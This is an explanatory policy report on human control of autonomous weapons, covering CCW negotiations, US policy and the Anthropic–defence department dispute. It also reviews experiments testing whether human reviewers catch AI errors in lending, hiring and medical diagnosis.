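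The ICRC tries to prevent this stretching through interpretation. It treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, but acknowledges that views differ. That reading still lets the commander make all eight judgements at noon, so it protects civilians only if he can foresee the eight strikes. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook doesn't think autonomous weapons inherently violate the law of war, but still recommends adding a standard of meaningful human control. His test covers time, geography and "discernment".

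A commander who followed the ICRC's interpretation of the existing rules would already have to reject the truck mission. The additional standard is most useful for constraining a commander who interprets "attack" broadly.

### Could it cost civilian lives?

Suppose pilots who choose each truck themselves hit a civilian one in 10 of every 100 strikes, and a future autonomous drone would do so in only 4. Requiring a pilot to choose would then lead to six more strikes on civilian trucks in every hundred. On a related point, Horowitz and Scharre think a definition of control is impractical if it rules out weapons that people already use without controversy, including some that make civilian casualties less likely.

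Crootof answers that "meaningful human control" should add to the protections of IHL and must not take priority in a way that undermines them. Horowitz and Scharre's account could also allow the better drone, as could Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, as long as somebody understood it and took responsibility for it.

The ICRC's limits could not, but the ICRC would question the figures. Whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and why, which a general profile captures poorly. An enemy will also try to deceive the sensors, so an error rate from peacetime trials may not hold in combat. These are good reasons to doubt that such a drone will exist soon. If one did prove itself in war, they would no longer apply, and the duty to minimise civilian harm might favour using it.

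*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) argues that a human should decide whether to use force, with respect for the value of the life at stake. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so it holds however much the technology improves, but anyone who relies on it has to accept the six additional strikes in the example.

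### Does planning matter more than the last click?

Before soldiers storm a building, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement and a local commander approves the mission. The soldiers may then have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in front of them is a civilian. Horowitz and Scharre point out that all these decisions are significant, and that the earlier ones allow more time to think. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* applies the same idea to an autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that asking only about the operator's control is a mistake, because developers designed the weapon and a campaign planner authorised its use in that area.

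Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, goes further, arguing that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control without anyone involved at the moment of attack, if commanders have properly followed targeting procedures such as NATO's. Others insist on a human decision close to the time of each attack. The strictest version, in a Geneva Academy briefing, requires active and constant (continuous or at least frequent) control over every individual attack.

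Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control needn't be near the strike in space or time. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would have to know so much. Before launching the drone, he would need to assess its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with IHL in that location, how much supervision the mission needs, whether his staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. He may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires him to. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, earlier human input cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. The ICRC similarly argues that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel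 an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

How much planning can achieve depends on what may change before the weapon fires. On the ship, little that matters is likely to change between the officer switching on the gun and the gun firing, so good design and careful rules of engagement provide most of the control. Over the town, the soldiers might abandon their trucks at two o'clock and families might flee in them. Even a careful plan made at noon would not stop a strike at three unless somebody was watching and could call the drone back.

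## Does the law require human control of weapons?

No treaty in force explicitly requires human control of weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but governments disagree about how much control those duties imply. They have spent years discussing this in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding.

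### What already binds

A commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack trucks in a town remains bound by international humanitarian law's rules on protecting civilians, and both he and his state can be held responsible if he breaks them. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for a member of the German parliament, argues that autonomous weapons do not violate international law as such. Their legality depends on what they can do and how people use them.

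Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them, as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes. States must determine whether using a weapon they develop or buy would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

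Whether these duties already require human control is disputed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the Geneva talks, the ICRC's delegate argued that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The delegate added that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. On this reading, the truck mission is probably already unlawful.

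Israel reads the law less strictly. According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an account of the same session in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, the Israeli delegation argued that IHL requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack. In its view, the law doesn't require a commander to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The commander might meet this standard if he had good intelligence at noon that only soldiers were driving the trucks, even if families were driving them by three o'clock.

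### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States oppose a new binding treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. The argument has some force, since the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to every weapon, including new ones. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and considered that autonomous weapons had big advantages under international humanitarian law. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

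Supporters of new rules are worried about accountability. Panama argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. Requiring human control would reduce the number of cases where a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody is to blame, but it couldn't prevent them all.

Austria made a better argument, that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. At the September talks, for example, delegates considered a clause to prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited", as IHL requires. According to Hankyoreh 21, Austria said the clause fully reflected existing law and had long been in the text without objection. Israel wanted to delete "anticipated", and the United States considered the clause redundant. These governments all accept IHL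 but couldn't agree on whether the clause restated it, so their lawyers would give different answers to a commander who asked if he may launch the truck drone.

### The draft of December 2025

The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project that supports a treaty, traces the history of this mandate in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The wording left open whether the text would become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing, so opponents of a treaty could help write it.

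The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft dated 18 December, contains wording that the experts had provisionally agreed on. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets its target parameters. The truck drone is therefore covered, even though the commander chose the model of truck.

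The draft would prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibitions apply to weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with IHL, and include the disputed clause on effects. For other autonomous weapons, the central provision is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law. The draft doesn't use the word "meaningful". States "should" ensure this control through measures that include the following:

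- They should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethical considerations.
- They should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
- They should ensure that the system can't significantly modify its own mission without human intervention, for example through real-time learning.
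- They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.
- They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The warship's anti-missile gun would meet these conditions easily. The truck drone would need stricter limits, but the draft doesn't specify how strict. One army might allow it ten minutes and one strike, while another might allow six hours and eight strikes. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the measures set no thresholds for area or time. The measures are also much weaker than the ICRC's own proposals, which would keep such weapons away from civilians altogether and prohibit those that target people.

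Under the draft, states should also conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who use them and guard against automation bias. Responsibility always remains with states and individuals.

### What the final report kept and cut

The experts adopted their final report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's definition of autonomous weapons, its restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law, and its affirmation that compliance requires human control and judgment. But it called the report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

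Human Rights Watch and Hankyoreh 21 both compared the outcome with earlier drafts. These are the main changes they found, together with the new definition:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and components that are "functionally integrated" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
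| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Cut |
| Making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | States must refrain, with narrow exceptions | Cut |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits on scale | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Included in the June 2026 draft | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard within the chain of command | Cut |
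| Significant modifications to existing weapons | A further legal review | Cut |
| Design and development | Rules must be taken into account at these stages | References cut |

According to a further United Nations transcript, the chair explained to delegates why the text no longer had a clause on manufacture. Some couldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. So he removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations.

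The argument over predictability and traceability was partly about definitions. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of the terms were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative then offered definitions. One defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it.

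Cutting traceability could make accountability harder to establish. If the drone destroys a family's truck, investigators need records to determine whether it misidentified the vehicle or the commander assigned it the wrong area. The report still requires, by the chair's account, that people be able to understand the use and expected effects of such weapons in different circumstances, but it no longer mentions keeping such records.

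The fate of the rule against a weapon modifying its own mission is less clear. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the cuts, but on the last afternoon Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that a human had authorised. The negotiators either removed the rule that night or kept some version of it.

### Why the order of the words mattered

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" attaches the word "human" only to judgment. Israel welcomed the change. It told the group that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates, whereas people can also exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom agreed with the new order because humans exercise only some of the controls that armed forces use. For example, a timer that shuts a drone down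 after ten minutes is also a control.

Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "direct or indirect" control could reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

The delegates also discussed whether a person must be able to act on her judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene usefully. The objection is fair for a ship's air-defence gun but much weaker for a drone that circles for six hours, and a rule could treat the two differently.

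The ICRC was mainly concerned that the listed measures might become optional. It maintained that all of them are necessary, even if their details vary, and asked the group to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Canada held that the measures were not cumulative obligations. If Canada is right, a state could comply by taking some of the measures and omitting others that would have protected the people in the town.

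The new definition may be broader than the old one. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The ship's gun probably qualifies, because it could kill an aircraft's crew even though its makers built it to stop missiles. A weapon that selects its own targets from a category, such as trucks of one model, also qualifies. If the commander had identified a particular convoy and sent the drone after it, the definition might not apply.

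In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that, as a side effect of the phrase "operating together", a sensor that merely could feed information to an autonomous weapon might count as part of it and need its own legal review. Modern weapons draw on networks of sensors and software, and the parts that contribute to a strike can change from one moment to the next. The chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

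None of this created new law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the express understanding that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. It also opposed treating the report as a step towards a treaty. France and Portugal, which view the text more favourably, also reminded the group that it wasn't negotiating a treaty.

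### The Review Conference

Support for going further had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. Midway through the Review Conference, which met from 16 to 21 November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That count is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a state can want binding rules without accepting this draft as the starting point.

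Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty, wanted the conference to authorise negotiations on a new protocol, arguing that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing. Other European governments were more cautious in the preceding talks. Switzerland called the near-final text the minimum basis for moving forward, and France could accept it. Britain wanted a new mandate that would keep the issue within the CCW and attract broad support, but it didn't call for a treaty in its September statement.

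Russia wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion. China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, agreed by consensus. China has supported prohibiting some autonomous weapons, but its 2022 working paper described the unacceptable kind so narrowly that a ban on those terms would affect very few real weapons. For example, a weapon would count only if nobody could stop it once it had started. The ICRC favours a binding treaty and published a working paper in August on the elements it considers critical (ICRC 2026).

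The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, describes a pledge to develop new rules within two years, without settling whether they will be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators argued over wording through the last night before the conference ended early on 21 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

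The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, presented the deal as a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. Supporters of a treaty gained a deadline and a commitment to develop rules. But the CCW still works by consensus, so any opponent can stop those rules from becoming binding when the two years are up.

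The ICRC's wish to protect people from being targets is also unfulfilled. The December 2025 draft contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and less than two weeks after the conference the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog, made the case for one.

Support has been much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025, 156 states voted in committee for a third, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported the first. In the adopted text, the Assembly calls on CCW members to complete the set of elements "with a view to future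 negotiations".

These resolutions aren't binding, and a state can vote for future negotiations without supporting particular limits. But they do show that enough states may be willing to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could have clear rules and still not apply to the armed forces most likely to use these weapons.

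### American policy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a defence department policy. The version of 25 January 2023, cited by Sari (2026), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Sari notes, the directive defines an operator as a person, so software can't supply the operator's judgment.

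The directive expressly covers autonomous weapons and sets conditions for developing and using them, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The American government says the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances. An officer could exercise that judgment when she switches on the ship's gun, and the commander of the truck drone could claim to have exercised it at noon.

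The procedural requirements are more specific. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces deploy them. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further human input. Some supervised defences, such as the ship's gun, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Because these rules are the department's own policy, the department can relax them without Congress's approval.

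### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

In February 2026, the defence department demanded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, let it use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might eventually be important for national defence. The department replied that it did not want to use the models for either purpose, but that a supplier should not dictate which lawful uses were allowed.

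President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute. Neither interim ruling decided how much human control a weapon needs.

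The dispute had practical consequences because American law contains no general ban on fully autonomous weapons, so permission for "any lawful purpose" could include them. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. The published wording bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a human decision for each strike. Anthropic's restriction would have applied regardless of what the directive allowed.

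### What American and Chinese leaders put in writing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement was a political commitment with no means of verification, and it did not cover conventional weapons such as the truck drone.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*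 (2026), but that is a general principle about AI. Even Bessent's version does not specify whether a human must approve each strike or only choose the type of target in advance.

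## Can people catch an AI system's errors in experiments?

Rules on loans, hiring and weapons rely on a person to notice when a machine is wrong. Experiments can test whether people notice, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. People catch some errors, but they also reject correct outputs, which can easily cancel out the benefit.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a lender's system makes yes-or-no decisions on loan applications and errs in a share p of cases. A reviewer who checks every decision corrects a share h of the errors and wrongly reverses a share f of the correct decisions. Because there are only two possible answers, reversing a wrong decision always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

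p × h > (1 − p) × f

If a lender's AI system errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 wrong decisions and 950 right ones. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors removes 20. If she also reverses 5% of the right decisions, she adds about 48 errors, which brings the total to about 78, compared with 50 if she had approved every decision.

This reviewer has some skill, since she is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so only 20 of her about 68 overrides correct an error. In a yes-or-no task, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. To break even, she could reverse no more than about 2% of the right decisions.

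The same reviewer would be very useful with a worse system and harmful with a better one:

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 50 | 20 | 48 | 78 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 56 |

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a lawmaker may consider some worse than others. If the 20 errors she removes are all wrongful refusals and the 48 she adds are all bad loans, her work is still worthwhile to anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is at least two and a half times as harmful as a bad loan.

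### 1,411 recruiters and bankers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

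In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters tried to pick the applicant who would do more sums, and bankers the one who would repay more. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 of them worked without AI, 474 with the fair system and 477 with the generic one.

Participants with an AI system saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic that counted, so users of the generic system could see that it had marked one applicant up for being a man and another down for being a woman. The researchers also told participants with an AI system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

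The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the system strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They lost money as a result. The fuller account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), reports that bankers without AI chose applicants who repaid 109 units on average, no better than a random choice. Bankers with the generic system got 110 units but would have got 120 by always following it. Recruiters chose people who did 59 sums without AI and 60 with the generic system, but would have got 65 by following its recommendations. These missed gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers trained the systems on the same applicants, keeping none back for a separate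 test.

The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. Those who used the fair system no longer favoured women, but the German professionals among them remained biased against Italians. The generic system's recommendations favoured men and Germans, and shifted choices towards both. The conference paper reports that users of the generic system discriminated against women overall, but the fuller account's breakdown shows this reversal mainly among male professionals.

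Human review didn't prevent discrimination, even though the reviewers mostly disregarded the system. A system can make people more discriminatory even if it rarely changes their choices. Suppose 1,000 choices between equally good German and Italian applicants would otherwise split evenly. If the system changes one choice in 20, always in favour of the German, the Germans win 550 to 450.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The Commission's own summaries make this less clear. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of system, but didn't mention how little they followed it. Both statements are accurate, but anyone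 who read only the later one would probably think the overseers were too deferential and needed to trust machines less, when they needed to tell good advice from bad.

The label "algorithm aversion" may be too definite. Participants who were confused by the task, or didn't much care about it, would have produced similar results. The actual participants rated the two systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each one worked. Whether they said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

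### Following a biased system

An American experiment found almost the opposite behavior. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online to screen CVs. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and choosing him showed that the participant wasn't paying attention.

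Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When a simulated AI system recommended only one group for a well-paid job, about 90% of participants' selections contained more people from that group. When the bias was milder, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between participants' choices and the system's.

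Distrusting the system only partly protected participants from its influence. When it recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor became much less likely to prefer white candidates than they had been without AI.

The design may explain much of the contrast with the Commission's experiment. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse one. The bias was visible only across many recommendations, and each participant saw just a few. The researchers also hadn't told participants that the system was biased. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers can follow a biased system without noticing the bias, but weaker evidence about whether they can reject a plainly bad candidate.

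### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and other measures on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

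People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than either alone where people were stronger.

Combining people with AI reduced accuracy mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a loan. In tasks such as writing text or making images, the average effect was slightly positive, though it could have been due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as many oversight laws require.

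Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides added about four more errors per 100 reviews than they removed. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, cutting the AI's errors from 27 per 100 photographs to 10. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

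Which comparison matters for the law depends on who or what would otherwise make the decision. If a loan officer would make it anyway, the figure of 0.64 is a reason to give her the software. If the lender's system could run alone and a law requires her to review it, the relevant comparison is with the system alone. Her involvement will probably reduce accuracy if the system is better at the task than she is. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when an AI is more accurate than people, they can improve simply by always accepting its advice, so it isn't clear why they should be involved at all unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

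The pattern also appears in research on generative AI, such as chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

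These figures aren't a direct test of how well people review an AI's output, because many of the tasks involved producing something with the AI's help. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed studies, which usually appear long after better models have replaced the ones they tested. But people evidently still couldn't reliably judge when to overrule an AI, even after the advance from simple classifiers to chatbots.

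### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical experiments often include wrong advice on purpose. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

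Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the misleading cases wrong. The gaps presumably reflect both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, isolates the harm better. Wrong AI recommendations lowered the participants' accuracy significantly below their baseline.

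Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

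The radiologists' problem was a low h, because they accepted wrong suggestions. The physicians with the language model seem to have had a high f, because they kept their own answers when the model had better ones. Telling radiologists to be more sceptical might help them, but the same instruction would probably have made the physicians' results worse.

### Recruiters who corrected the system

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did correct a skewed system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could review this list before searching the database by hand, or skip the list.

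Kaya and Bogers scored each group of candidates by how often women in the database appeared in it compared with men, with 1 meaning equal rates. In vacancies where recruiters used the AI's list, the score was 0.71 for its top recommendations, 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from it, and 0.88 for those they found in their own later searches. The score for everyone they contacted for these vacancies was 0.85, compared with 0.81 in vacancies where they skipped the list.

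The lists of candidates became more balanced at each step, from those recruiters saw, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny explains the improvement. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender in the search results, so the recruiters probably weren't just trying to balance the numbers.

This is stronger evidence than most laboratory results in one respect, because the recruiters were doing their normal jobs. But they chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy was, so the advantage of using the list over skipping it may reflect differences between vacancies. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.79 doesn't have this problem, since it compares the AI's choices with the recruiters' choices in the same vacancies. Neither figure measures whether the recruiters picked more suitable people.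 Kaya also works for Jobindex.

The Jobindex recruiters had an advantage over Wilson's participants, who had to pick three people from a fixed set of five. A recruiter who found the AI's list unsatisfactory could look for other candidates.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that a system has relied on the wrong facts, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the experiments being compared also differed in other ways.

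In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two groups showed no statistically significant improvement.

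Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses offer limited support for this. Radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw little or none. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it did not. The benefit was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, although this left out the cases in which the reasoning could have mattered most.

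Still, radiologists in both of these groups rejected about seven in ten of the model's wrong diagnoses, much better than the mammogram readers did. The list of five did the most harm when the model was wrong. Radiologists who saw it gave the model's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of such cases, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks like a careful colleague's work.

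Other medical studies are less encouraging. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that when a language model gave misleading answers, physicians often kept their original answers or changed to worse ones. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. They tended to rate the misleading answers neutral or poor, so some may have sensed a problem they couldn't fix.

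Feedback may account for some of these differences. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received both explanations and feedback on whether the decisions were right, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two. An effect of feedback is plausible, since people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong. But the finding is tentative, because few of the experiments gave feedback and the reanalysis doesn't show that feedback caused the difference.

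This would be a serious problem for loan officers. An officer who approves a loan eventually learns whether the customer repaid it, but if she confirms the system's refusal, she never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. She therefore gets no feedback on the system's wrongful refusals.

Practice without good feedback may do little to help people catch an AI system's errors. A researcher reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they had received an explanation of it and used it for several rounds. The account appeared in an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal.

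### Warnings, training and the order of judgement

The Commission's experiment casts some doubt on whether the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for would help. Participants knew from a warning that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. However, the warning was about the system's bias, not their own tendency to trust the system. Everyone who used the generic system received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed it even more without one. A proper test would give the same faulty system to two groups and warn only one of them.

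Training has produced mixed results. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recent work suggests that doctors may benefit more from language models if they are also trained in AI literacy. But a randomised trial cited in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found automation bias even among physicians with such training. These findings are compatible, because training could help doctors use good advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

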